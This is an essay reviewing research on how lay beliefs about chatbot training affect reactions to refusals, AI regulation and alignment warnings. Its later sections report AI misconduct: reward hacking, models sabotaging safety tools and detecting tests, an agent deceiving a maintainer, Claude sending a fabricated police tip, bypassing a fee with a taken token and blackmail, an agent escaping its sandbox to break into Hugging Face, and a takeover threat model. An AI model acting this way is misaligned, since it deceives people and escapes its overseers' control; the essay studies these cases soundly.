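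The essay also describes The Future of Free Speech's own survey of 33 countries. In every country, fewer than half of respondents supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag, and no more than 38% approved of political deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of politicians). The group opposes restrictions on such content, so it had no obvious reason to word its questions to favour them.

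Americans seem less tolerant of AI-generated content than of other people's speech. Reason's *Survey* (2025), an article on the American results, reports that 80% of Trump voters and 74% of Harris voters would tolerate speech that offends their religion. Only 21.5% of Americans tolerated sensitive AI-generated content such as political deepfakes, and 53% wanted the government to regulate AI-generated speech. Deepfakes must account for part of the difference, because they can deceive people as well as offend them. But support for AI content that might offend religious beliefs was below half in the United States too.

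Folk theories could contribute to this difference. People who think programmers write a chatbot's replies may regard an insult from it as the company's own, while people who think of the chatbot as a tool may regard the same words as the user's speech and therefore more deserving of protection. These polls included no question about how AI produces its answers, so the idea remains untested.

### An experiment with five ways of responding

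People who answer these polls are probably imagining somebody else's request. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 Americans, recruited through the study website Prolific, to play the part of the user. Each participant dealt with four chatbots, one for each of four concerns: offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information, and privacy. Participants chose topics from a list, read two requests for each chatbot, and imagined having the motive given with each request. This produced eight judgements per person, or 3,840 in total.

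Each pair had one innocent motive and one harmful one, but the requests themselves sounded harmless. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or might want jokes to use against a group. GPT-4o wrote the replies in advance. In each pair, the chatbot complied fully with one request and declined or held back on the other, sometimes declining the innocent one. Participants then rated the reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration.

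| Way of responding | What the chatbot did | How people reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Answered completely and specifically | Best |
| Partial compliance | Gave general information without actionable detail, and did not say it was declining | Less than half the damage to positive ratings that a direct refusal did |
| Explained refusal | Declined and gave a reason | In between, with relatively good ratings for transparency |
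| Redirection | Declined and offered something related and safer | In between, slightly behind an explained refusal |
| Direct refusal | Declined without elaboration | Worst, especially for helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again |

Participants preferred full compliance even when the character they were playing had a harmful motive, and motive by itself had almost no effect on the ratings. This is weaker evidence of indifference to harm than it seems, because the researchers had checked that no reply contained anything harmful. A participant imagining bad intentions towards some group still received only a list of classic jokes. Participants were also rating how well the chatbot served their character, and the researchers could not confirm that they stayed in character. A participant could rate the jokes as helpful to that character without thinking a chatbot should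 give instructions for a poison.

The effect of a user's motive depended on the type of reply. People playing a user with a harmful motive reacted worse to a refusal than people playing an innocent user. This complicates any plan to win acceptance by refusing only users with harmful motives, since they may mind refusals the most, although a company has little reason to care about their satisfaction.

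People may have liked partial compliance partly because they didn't recognise it as a refusal. Zheng and colleagues call it an illusion of compliance and compare it to the tact people use in awkward conversations. If the chatbot gives the man with the shed some general remarks about how locks work, he may conclude that it did its best. He will be less annoyed, but he can hardly accept a safety rule he doesn't know about. Explained refusals better test whether people accept the rule, and people liked them less.

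The researchers also found that common training tools give low scores to the replies people minded least. They had five reward models, and GPT-4o acting as a judge, score all five ways of responding. Partial compliance often ranked last among the refusals, and several reward models ranked direct refusal first when the user's motive was harmful. Training a chatbot on those scores would therefore push it towards the refusals that users dislike most. The nine chatbots the researchers tested seldom used partial compliance, but newer models may respond differently.

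In Zheng and colleagues' study, the best predictor of people's ratings was whether the reply matched their expectations, so folk theories could influence how people react to a refusal. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up stored answers might expect it to provide any fact that exists, while someone who thinks of it as a cautious employee might expect it to refuse occasionally. But the researchers didn't ask participants how they thought chatbots work, and their expectations could equally have come from earlier use.

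### Refusals because the chatbot does not know

A chatbot may also refuse because it can't answer reliably. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 Americans read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Each came with a correct answer, a plausible false one or a refusal. The chatbot refused zero, two or four questions, depending on the group, and some groups also saw a short reason for each refusal.

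On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated answers, true and false combined, about 1.9 points more satisfying than refusals. They rated true answers only about 0.75 points more satisfying than false ones. Nahar and colleagues emphasise that people preferred false answers to refusals even though they recognised the false answers as less accurate. But that recognition was limited. Accuracy ratings averaged about 3.9 for true answers and 3.1 for false ones, so many participants probably believed much of what the false answers said.

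Giving a reason helped only when refusals were rare. When the chatbot refused two questions, explaining that it had found too little or conflicting information raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase that was not significant. People also rated a chatbot's answers as no more accurate if it sometimes refused, so they evidently didn't take a refusal as a sign that it was being careful with its other answers.

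These results may not carry over to safety refusals. Users can hear "I won't help with that" as an accusation rather than as an admission of a limitation, like "I can't find out." Nahar and colleagues cite research by Pasch, which found that users rated refusals on ethical grounds substantially lower. The Nahar study itself suggests an explanation for people's reactions that is unrelated to training. People with a stronger need for cognitive closure (a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity) gave chatbots that refused worse ratings overall.

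### Knowledge of AI and support for rules

A belief about how models are trained could make people either more or less willing to accept safety rules. People who hold the programmed-rules view may think regulation is easy, since a law can tell programmers which rules to write, but they may also resent a refusal as an employee's decision about them. People who hold the neutral-core view may oppose safety training because they think it spoils the model, or welcome it because it seems easy to add and remove. If people drew these opposing conclusions equally often, the belief's average effect on support for rules would be zero, even though it influenced many of them.

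The largest study relating knowledge of AI to policy views is Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" at 5.3 out of 7. More knowledgeable people agreed more strongly, after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, perceived risk and several other characteristics. They had not planned this analysis in advance.

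The survey's measure of knowledge had little to do with how models are trained. To count as knowledgeable, people had to identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company, and deepfakes as something people fear from AI. About 23% got all three right. Somebody who follows the news could answer correctly and still believe that programmers write every word a chatbot produces. They would also have read about the harms that make regulation seem necessary.

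Lundgren and Tallberg also showed each respondent nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked them to choose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because the researchers assigned these features at random, they could measure how much each one changed people's choices. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation.

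Knowledgeable people preferred safety about as much as everyone else, though they had a stronger preference for governments, rather than firms, to write the rules. People with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job had a weaker preference for safety than people with none of these. So well-informed respondents were more likely to say that AI needs rules, but no more likely to want those rules to put safety first.

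A German survey had different results. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the answers 1,506 people gave in June 2023. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's political orientation and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. However, the survey measured how informed people felt, not what they knew, and people can feel well informed about AI and still have a mistaken theory of it.

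None of these studies isolates the effect of beliefs about training. Searchlight's public data could help, but nobody appears to have compared respondents' answers about how chatbots work with their views on regulation. That would mean comparing support for regulation between respondents who chose the database answer and those who chose the prediction answer. Given the survey's margin of error, a gap of about seven percentage points would probably not be due to chance, but it wouldn't show that the belief had caused the opinion.

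### Party, trust, use and caution

How party affects the answers depends on the question. In the Annenberg survey from early 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats in favour of regulating AI. One likely reason is that Annenberg asked people to judge the government while a Republican was president, so Democrats could answer "too little" partly to criticise him.

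Democrats and Republicans disagree less about regulating AI than about regulating business in general. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters for an advocacy group, asked what worried people more about regulating AI, and then about regulating business in general. The shares of Democrats and Republicans who gave each answer differed by at least 34 points on business but by no more than 9 on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg also found no significant link between left-right ideology and support for regulating AI. Party therefore can't explain most of the support, although a study of folk theories would have to account for it.

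In a CNN poll that Good Morning America reported, 69% of Americans had little or no trust in companies developing AI tools. But in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, trust in technology firms had no significant association with support for regulation in general. It was more closely related to views on who should write the rules, with people who trusted the firms having a weaker preference for government.

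Trust in AI itself is harder to separate from folk theories. Gallup found that among people who favoured keeping rules for safety and data security, 30% trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 56% of those who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. If the lookup view makes people trust chatbots more, it could thereby make them see less need for rules. A researcher who adjusted for trust would then remove part of that effect.

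Personal use of AI could hide a link between knowledge of how chatbots learn and support for rules. In early 2026, 60% of heavy users in Annenberg's report said the government had done too little, compared with 70% of light users and 67% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Frequent users in Searchlight's survey knew more about how chatbots learn. If that knowledge increases support for rules while frequent use reduces it, the two effects could cancel out, as they seemed to in the Polish study of health advice.

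Age causes a similar problem. In the same Annenberg survey, 73% of people aged 65 or over said "too little", compared with 57% of those aged 30 to 49, and Searchlight found that older people leaned towards the programmed-rules view. A researcher might therefore find a link between that view and wanting more regulation simply because many people who hold it are older. The youngest adults don't fit this pattern, since 70% of them also said "too little", and Searchlight's youngest respondents knew the most about how chatbots learn.

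General caution is the simplest explanation. Among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 83% told Annenberg that the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a risk more strongly supported regulation and putting safety first. Much of this caution isn't specific to AI. In YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025), 71% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, but 69% wanted more for pharmaceuticals, 61% for social media and 58% for gambling. Someone who wants tighter rules for all of these will probably want them for chatbots too, whatever they think about how chatbots work.

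## How beliefs about training affect the hearing of alignment warnings

People can understand some warnings about AI without a theory of how models are trained, such as the warning that criminals might use a chatbot to write scam emails. A warning about misaligned AI is harder to follow because it concerns things a system might do without anybody asking for them. Whether that sounds possible depends partly on where the listener thinks a system's behaviour comes from.

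### Christiano's warning

Wells (2026, *Driverless*) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF at OpenAI, opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought the odds were "something like a coin flip" if developers went ahead as fast as possible. He told a podcast interviewer that the risk for the next year alone looked more like 10% than 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

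According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the lectures, argue that RLHF gives a model an incentive to get a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Hinton said that getting a system to produce answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended".

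Suppose developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model can earn the reward by writing good code or by altering the tests so that anything passes, which researchers call reward hacking. If the grading doesn't distinguish between the two, training strengthens both. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 Anthropic paper on an experimental model trained on real coding tasks. The model began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to do either.

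Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code to a software project, then invented a user of the product to persuade the project's human maintainer that the code was reasonable. The test shows that a model can deceive people to complete a task, but not which part of the training was responsible.

### What a listener has to believe

The warning makes sense only to someone who accepts, at least roughly, the following:

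1. Training produces most of what a model does, and nobody writes its behaviour line by line.
2. Training rewards a score, and a model can raise the score without doing what people wanted.
3. Habits that earned high scores can carry over to situations that nobody trained the model on.
4. A model can act in the world and work towards a result, whether or not it feels anything.
5. Developers cannot reliably find a bad habit by testing, or simply delete it.

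Christiano's reason for the fifth, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, was that models can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they predict the evaluator is looking for. He expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he told Patel that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

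A person could accept all five and still think that 50 percent is far too high an estimate of the chance of a takeover, since a takeover would also require great ability and considerable human failure. But someone who rejects one of them may dismiss the warning before considering how likely a takeover is.

| View | Premises it lacks | How the warning may sound |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed-rules | 1 and 5, because somebody wrote the behaviour and can delete it | The company is making excuses for its programmers |
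| Lookup | 3 and 4, because stored answers have no habits and do nothing by themselves | A database is going to take over |
| Mirror | 2, because the model reflects people and no score comes into it | AI will be as bad as we are, but no worse |
| Sentient-learner | 4, because working towards a result requires feelings and desires | The machines will come to resent us |
| Neutral-core | 5, because developers can remove whatever training added | Safety training is the problem, so take it off |

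These are inferences from each view, not survey findings. The last row is the least obvious. Someone who hears that rewards teach a model to cheat could reasonably conclude that a base model, which was never trained on rewards, must be safer. It is probably less likely to game a grader, but it also hasn't learned to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests.

The sentient-learner view can lead people to opposite conclusions about the warning. Those who believe AI has feelings may find a takeover easy to imagine, while those who think AI would need feelings to be dangerous, and that it has none, may see nothing to worry about.

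Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives some idea of how often such premises matter. The statement, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and 59% of Americans agreed with it while 26% disagreed. Of those who explained why they disagreed, 8.8% mentioned that AI would be under our control, and 5% that it could not do harm because it was not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous. More people said that other problems mattered more, or simply rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction (23.4%). Few people therefore gave a reason that clearly involved how AI works, though some of those who flatly rejected extinction may have had one in mind, since people seldom spell out their assumptions in a survey comment.

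### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send police information about unsolved killings. According to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), an automated test had the model visit randomly selected web pages, think of example tasks and perform them. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

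The model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website contained no description. The message asked the police to get in touch, but the model left the name and contact fields empty. The tip was flagged as spam and did not reach investigators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after it was sent, and alerted the police on October 7.

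Each folk theory implies a different culprit and a different remedy. These are inferences from the theories, not a record of what the public thought about the case.

| Account | What happened | Who is to blame | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed-rules view | Someone wrote a bad rule or left one out | The programmer | Write a better rule |
| Lookup view | The chatbot found an old tip and sent it | Whoever stored it | Delete the record |
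| Mirror view | The chatbot did what people do online | Hoaxers, or people in general | Clean up the data, or put up with it |
| Sentient-learner view | The chatbot lied | The chatbot | Punish it, or teach it to be honest |
| Neutral-core view | The safety layer let a neutral machine's output through | Whoever built the layer | Add a stronger one |
| Training | The model produced a likely text for the form and carried on to the end of the task | The people who trained it, set up the test and failed to watch it | More training, less access, checks before it sends anything, and monitoring |

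The programmed-rules view explains this incident fairly well, because people wrote the instructions and left a gap in them. But nobody wrote the tip, and banning form submissions would not have solved the wider problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other incidents, in most of which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

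A detective who believed that chatbots only repeat stored information might have wasted time looking for a witness behind the tip.

The mirror view is right that the wording probably came from human writing, since real tips and crime stories contain many sentences like it. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* supports the view with a separate case, reporting that Anthropic traced blackmail by Claude to internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Blaming novelists and forum posters would achieve little, though, because only Anthropic can retrain Claude. The company says its newer models no longer engage in blackmail.

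The police objected to "an AI system presenting fabricated information as though it came from a person". That description is accurate whether or not Claude meant to deceive anyone, while "lie", though a natural word for the tip, implies that it did. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content for its task, but says its view may change. The tip's empty contact fields fit that explanation, though many human tipsters also leave them blank. Reprimanding Claude afterwards would not have changed its weights.

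The account based on training is also incomplete, because Anthropic's explanation does not identify what in the training made the model press "submit". Post-training may have rewarded finishing tasks, which for a form includes submitting it. That would be a mild version of Christiano's worry, in which a model does what counts as success instead of what anyone wanted. But the model may have just followed a badly drafted instruction, so the case is weak evidence for the warning.

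Anthropic shut down the testing process responsible, added a validation step for future tests, and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company also said it was changing its training, while acknowledging that alignment training alone was not yet sufficient. Someone who believes that deleting one rule would solve the problem may see so many measures as a sign of panic or incompetence.

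Disagreement about who is to blame matters more in a serious incident. In Toronto, Christiano warned that an AI resisting a shutdown could create confusion among ordinary people about whether AI, the government or a technology company had caused the trouble. Some of that confusion might arise without any effort by the AI, because people already disagree about who controls what it does.

### Three slogans

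Most people hear about training through a phrase, if at all. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever larger language models. Their claim that models stitch together language without reference to its meaning was, as Lin points out, only one part of a wider critique of data and social harm. The phrase still makes that critique easy to grasp, because a parrot may repeat an insult it has heard, and its owner should have been more careful about what it heard.

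It is hard to imagine a parrot scheming against its owner, so people who take "stochastic parrot" as a full description of AI have a ready reason to dismiss Christiano's warnings. Yet "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper the phrase comes from, was itself a warning. Lin argues that calling models mere parrots understates the risks from their unreliability, scale and misuse.

"Just autocomplete" has no single source, and it describes the mechanism almost correctly, except for the word "just". Lin explains how prediction can turn into action. Software treats some of the model's output as a command, such as a database query, carries it out and adds the result to the next prompt. The model then predicts again. The loop as a whole makes decisions, although every step in it is still next-token prediction. The Philadelphia tip was autocomplete in this sense, and it still reached a police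 website. The slogan leads people to expect invented facts, but someone who pictures the suggestions on a phone keyboard will find it hard to believe that the same mechanism could break into a server.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that AI is grown, not crafted, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that the world should stop the race to build superintelligence. They mean that engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a model's weights but not how the resulting weights produce its behaviour. This is right about the weights, and it directly corrects the view that programmers write a model's rules. The comparison to growing also makes it easy to believe that a model could behave in unintended ways and that this behaviour would be hard to remove, since a gardener cannot alter a seed to remove one branch from the plant.

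But developers craft a great deal. They choose the texts, write example answers, decide what to reward and draft the system prompt, and groups outside DeepSeek deliberately changed R1's political answers. The word "grown" can make these choices seem like natural events. It may also suggest a living thing with a nature of its own, which is close to the sentient-learner view, or imply that nobody is responsible, although we hold farmers responsible for what they sell. And the phrase doesn't explain why the result would be dangerous. Many things people grow are harmless, so a listener still needs the second premise, about scores and what people wanted.

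### Whether a short message needs a slogan

Lin objects that when people use slogans as complete descriptions, the debate divides between those who think AI is trivial and those who think it is a new kind of mind. Neither side has much reason to ask what a company rewarded its model for. A slogan can also outlast the systems it described. A reader who learned "just autocomplete" from a chatbot that only wrote text may still rely on it when the product can send emails and run programs.

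Lin wants anyone describing what a model can do to specify the surrounding software, the tools and the method of selecting tokens. That is sensible in a research paper, but a campaigner with ten seconds on the radio has to leave out nearly all of it. A slogan may be good enough if it corrects the belief that most gets in the way of understanding the rest. A third of Searchlight's respondents thought that AI learns to write from rules written by programmers, and for them the slogan "grown, not crafted" would replace a serious mistake with a smaller one.

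This defence works only if people treat the phrase as a starting point for learning more. It works better for "grown", which may at least lead someone to ask how, than for "just autocomplete", which implies there is nothing more to learn. Campaigners can also avoid describing how training works. Hinton told the Toronto audience that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. This is short and doesn't suggest that the machine is alive, but it doesn't explain why an intelligent machine might want something else, which a sceptical listener would want to know.

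### Message tests

The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to register their reactions to messages about AI risk as they listened. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), describes two rounds. In the first script, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

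The second script replaced the executives with an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during a security evaluation and broke into systems at the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that risks that had seemed like conjecture in the first round now seemed real.

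The incident probably contributed to the improvement, but the report gives no scores or numbers of participants, and the script had changed in other ways. For example, the claim that AI makes people dumber had failed because users didn't think it was making them dumber, so the researchers replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which did better. In the first round, the focus groups also supported the six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so they evidently didn't need to understand the danger to agree to the precautions.

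A listener can see from a story like this that an AI did something its makers had not intended, without understanding rewards or most of the argument's other premises. But people still need some theory to explain what happened, and in these groups they turned to films, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. The script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, so the comparison was not entirely their own. Machines in such films often have minds and motives. Someone who understands the incident that way may believe the warning for a reason Christiano didn't give, and then look for signs of hatred in a model when the problem is in how people graded it.

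People who are convinced that a risk is real don't necessarily act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Threats to humanity's survival came last in every demographic group. The paper's explanations are that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. None of these depends on what people believe about training, so someone who understood reward hacking perfectly might still find a story about a child more moving. The test predates the incidents of 2026, which gave campaigners better material.

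Arguments alone seem to change few minds. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary and so a weak source, describes a survey of about 570 people. Reading arguments for existential risk raised their estimates of it by 1.3% on average. When people also read counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them. The answer format (text box, slider or buttons) also made a significant difference, so an effect as small as 1.3% may depend heavily on the format used.

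These tests varied the topic, the messenger or the presence of a counterargument. To find out whether a belief about training affects how people hear a warning, researchers would have to vary the belief. They could tell one group that AI is grown, another that it is autocomplete and a third how rewards work, then give everyone Christiano's warning and ask what went wrong in Philadelphia, who was responsible and what the company should do next.

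## Experiments that change how people think models work

Surveys can show that people who know more about chatbots hold different opinions of them, but not that the knowledge caused the difference. To test that, researchers have to give some people, ideally chosen at random, a new account of how models work and compare them with people who did not get it. Several teams have done this with videos, tutorials and school workshops.

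A woman who watches a video explaining that a chatbot predicts one word at a time may learn more about training. She may also think the chatbot has less of a mind, rely less on its answers, or change her opinion about whether it should refuse to explain how to make a poison. People often treat these four outcomes as one, but one can change without the others. For example, she could learn exactly how prediction works and still follow the chatbot's advice on her tax return.

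### Knowledge of training

In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) had students in a first-year computing course at a Finnish university train small language models. Their tool runs in a web browser. A student picks a model size and some text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, then watches the output turn from random characters into recognisable writing, usually within minutes.

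Before and after this homework, the students explained in writing why language models sometimes produce false or nonsensical text. Of the participants, 162 answered both times and let the researchers use their answers. Mentions of misconceptions fell from 37 to 10. The misconceptions included the ideas that the model had failed to search the web properly, a form of the lookup view, and that it had mistranslated an English answer into Finnish. The share of students who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%.

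The study had no control group, so it cannot show how much of this change the tool produced. Students answered the same questions twice, and the first round may have prompted some of them to look up the answer. The homework also asked them to describe how and why the model changed during training, which hinted at the kind of explanation their teachers wanted. A second class that answered the questions twice but spent the week on something else would have shown how much these influences mattered. The activity probably did teach the students something, since the change was large for a single week and the course had not yet covered machine learning in lectures.

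Some of what the students learned applies better to small models than to large ones. They often wrote that the training data was too small or the training too short. That was true of the models they had just built, but it doesn't explain well why a chatbot trained on trillions of tokens invents a court case. The activity also covered training on text but not on the human rankings that teach a chatbot to refuse. A student could finish it with a much better theory of pretraining and still hold the neutral-core view.

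The tutorial in Fan, Ge and colleagues' *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) covers post-training. The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to either the tutorial, which took about 15 minutes, or a video on the history of AI. In the tutorial, people play the part of a model by guessing the next token, then imitating sample answers, then choosing between pairs of replies to raise a reward score. One task shows how a model learns to refuse harmful requests.

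People who took the tutorial rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70 on average, compared with 51.4 for those who watched the video, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. But the questionnaire used statements such as "I can explain how AI is trained", and anyone who has just finished a tutorial on training has a reason to agree. The researchers tested knowledge with only two multiple-choice questions, both about what models can and cannot do, and the tutorial group did better on them.

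### Attribution of mind

Chen and colleagues, in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested three ways of describing language models. In November 2024 they recruited 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of computing and randomly assigned each to watch one of three videos or no video. The videos were under five minutes long and had the same narrator and much the same structure.

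The machine video explained next-word prediction, using the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." to show how a model uses clues to pick among likely words. The tool video listed uses and gave tips on wording requests. The companion video compared talking to a model with talking to a close friend who truly cares, and called models "social and intelligent beings". Everyone then rated models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable).

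| Average rating | Companion video | The other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like models are (a separate question) | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The overall difference of 0.36 points is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, judging by the width of the confidence intervals. This is a moderate effect for a five-minute video, but an average of 2.15 for emotional capacities is still close to "not at all". To check whether people were simply repeating what the video told them, the researchers left out the five capacities it mentioned, and the difference remained. The difference also appeared in a second experiment in August 2025, in which 604 new participants rated ten of the capacities.

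The machine and tool videos did not noticeably lower the ratings compared with those from people who saw no video, who averaged 2.44. Ratings of emotional capacities were already near the bottom of the scale, but ratings of cognitive capacities could have fallen much further. Explaining next-word prediction evidently didn't convince people that a model cannot reason or remember, and that explanation alone shouldn't have convinced them.

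People who watched the companion video attributed more of a mind to models than those who watched the tool video, but trusted models' outputs less (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7). People who watched the machine video, which explained models mechanically, felt more positive about models than those who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48).

About 94% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree and two thirds were women, so they were not typical of Americans. They also had to stay on each page for as long as the video lasted, whereas people can leave an advertisement or news report at any time.

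In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) changed what people believed about the motives of a mental health chatbot. They told some people that it had caring motives, others that it had manipulative motives, and the rest that it had none. In one experiment, all 160 people talked to the same chatbot, which used GPT-3. In another, all 150 talked to ELIZA, a much simpler program that follows written rules.

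| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Told "caring" | Told "no motives" | Told "manipulative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3: empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| GPT-3: effective at giving advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
| ELIZA: empathetic | 1.96 | 1.49 | 1.62 |

The statement about motives made a significant difference to all three ratings of the GPT-3 chatbot but to neither of the ELIZA ratings shown here. Most people thought ELIZA talked nonsense, and a kind description evidently couldn't make up for that. GPT-3 is several generations old, and people who now use chatbots every day may be harder to sway with a single statement.

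After the conversation, participants said what motive they thought the chatbot really had. Those who thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative rated its trustworthiness at 2.38, compared with 3.81 among those who had been told it was manipulative. People also formed this impression from the conversation itself, so the lower rating can't be treated as the effect of the belief.

When people thought a GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative, both their messages and the chatbot's became more negative as the conversation went on. In *Trusting ChatGPT helps to improve it*, Pataranutaporn told Ponjoan that a description of an AI changes how people behave, which changes how the tool behaves. This is plausible, but a conversation that became negative for some other reason could also have made people suspect manipulation.

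Users also form ideas about a model's mind from using the product. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) proposes that showing a single, definitive-looking reply encourages people to see a chatbot as a knowledgeable expert, because they never see the other replies it might have given. If so, daily use reinforces that impression and may weaken the effect of a five-minute video.

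### Reliance on answers

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the videos changed how people used a chatbot's answers. For each of eight difficult questions, participants read a reply from "Theta", a fictitious chatbot, and then chose between two options. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One reply stated that people can dive at Port Royal, a sunken city off Jamaica, then that the government had completely banned diving there, then that tour companies offer dives.

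The researchers measured reliance by how often people chose the same option as Theta, which was about 75% of the time. The video made no significant difference to the overall rate (the four groups ranged from 74.4% to 76.6%) and changed reliance only when Theta contradicted itself.

| How often people agreed with Theta | Consistent reply | Self-contradictory reply | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 85% | 62% | 23 points |
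| Those who saw the machine video | 87% | 57% | 30 points |

The machine video therefore seems to have made people read more critically, or at least react more strongly when they noticed a contradiction. But doubting all of Theta's self-contradictory replies would not improve anyone's score, because half of them were right. Across all groups, people chose the right answer about 45% of the time whether or not Theta contradicted itself. That is slightly worse than chance, probably because many questions had surprising answers.

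People who credited models with more cognitive ability agreed with Theta more often, and each extra point on the scale raised the odds of agreement by about 18%. The companion video raised those ratings but did not significantly raise agreement. The two results are compatible, because at that rate a half-point rise would increase agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. Using Theta's answers also seemed to lower people's opinion of models. Among those who saw the companion video, ratings of cognitive capacities averaged 5.83 before the questions and 5.41 after them, though the two averages came from different people.

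*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) extends the idea of describing a chatbot's motives. People relied less on an AI for writing help when researchers presented it as possibly having its own values. The paper also cites earlier research in which explaining an AI's particular recommendations did not, by itself, stop people from relying on them too much.

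Fan and colleagues measured resistance to persuasion, which is closely related to reliance. After the tutorial or the history video, each participant talked with a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money for no stated reason, or steered them towards a "featured" hotel. No real money changed hands. Those who had taken the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than those who had watched the video, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 65%.

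This result doesn't show that knowledge of training protects people, because the tutorial also taught them how chatbots use emotional appeals and tailor messages to each person. The history video had no matching material. Higher self-rated AI literacy did not predict resistance. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so lower trust can't explain the difference between them. The tutorial appeared to reduce both donations to charity and payments to the chatbot that gave no reason, so it may have made people warier of any request from a chatbot.

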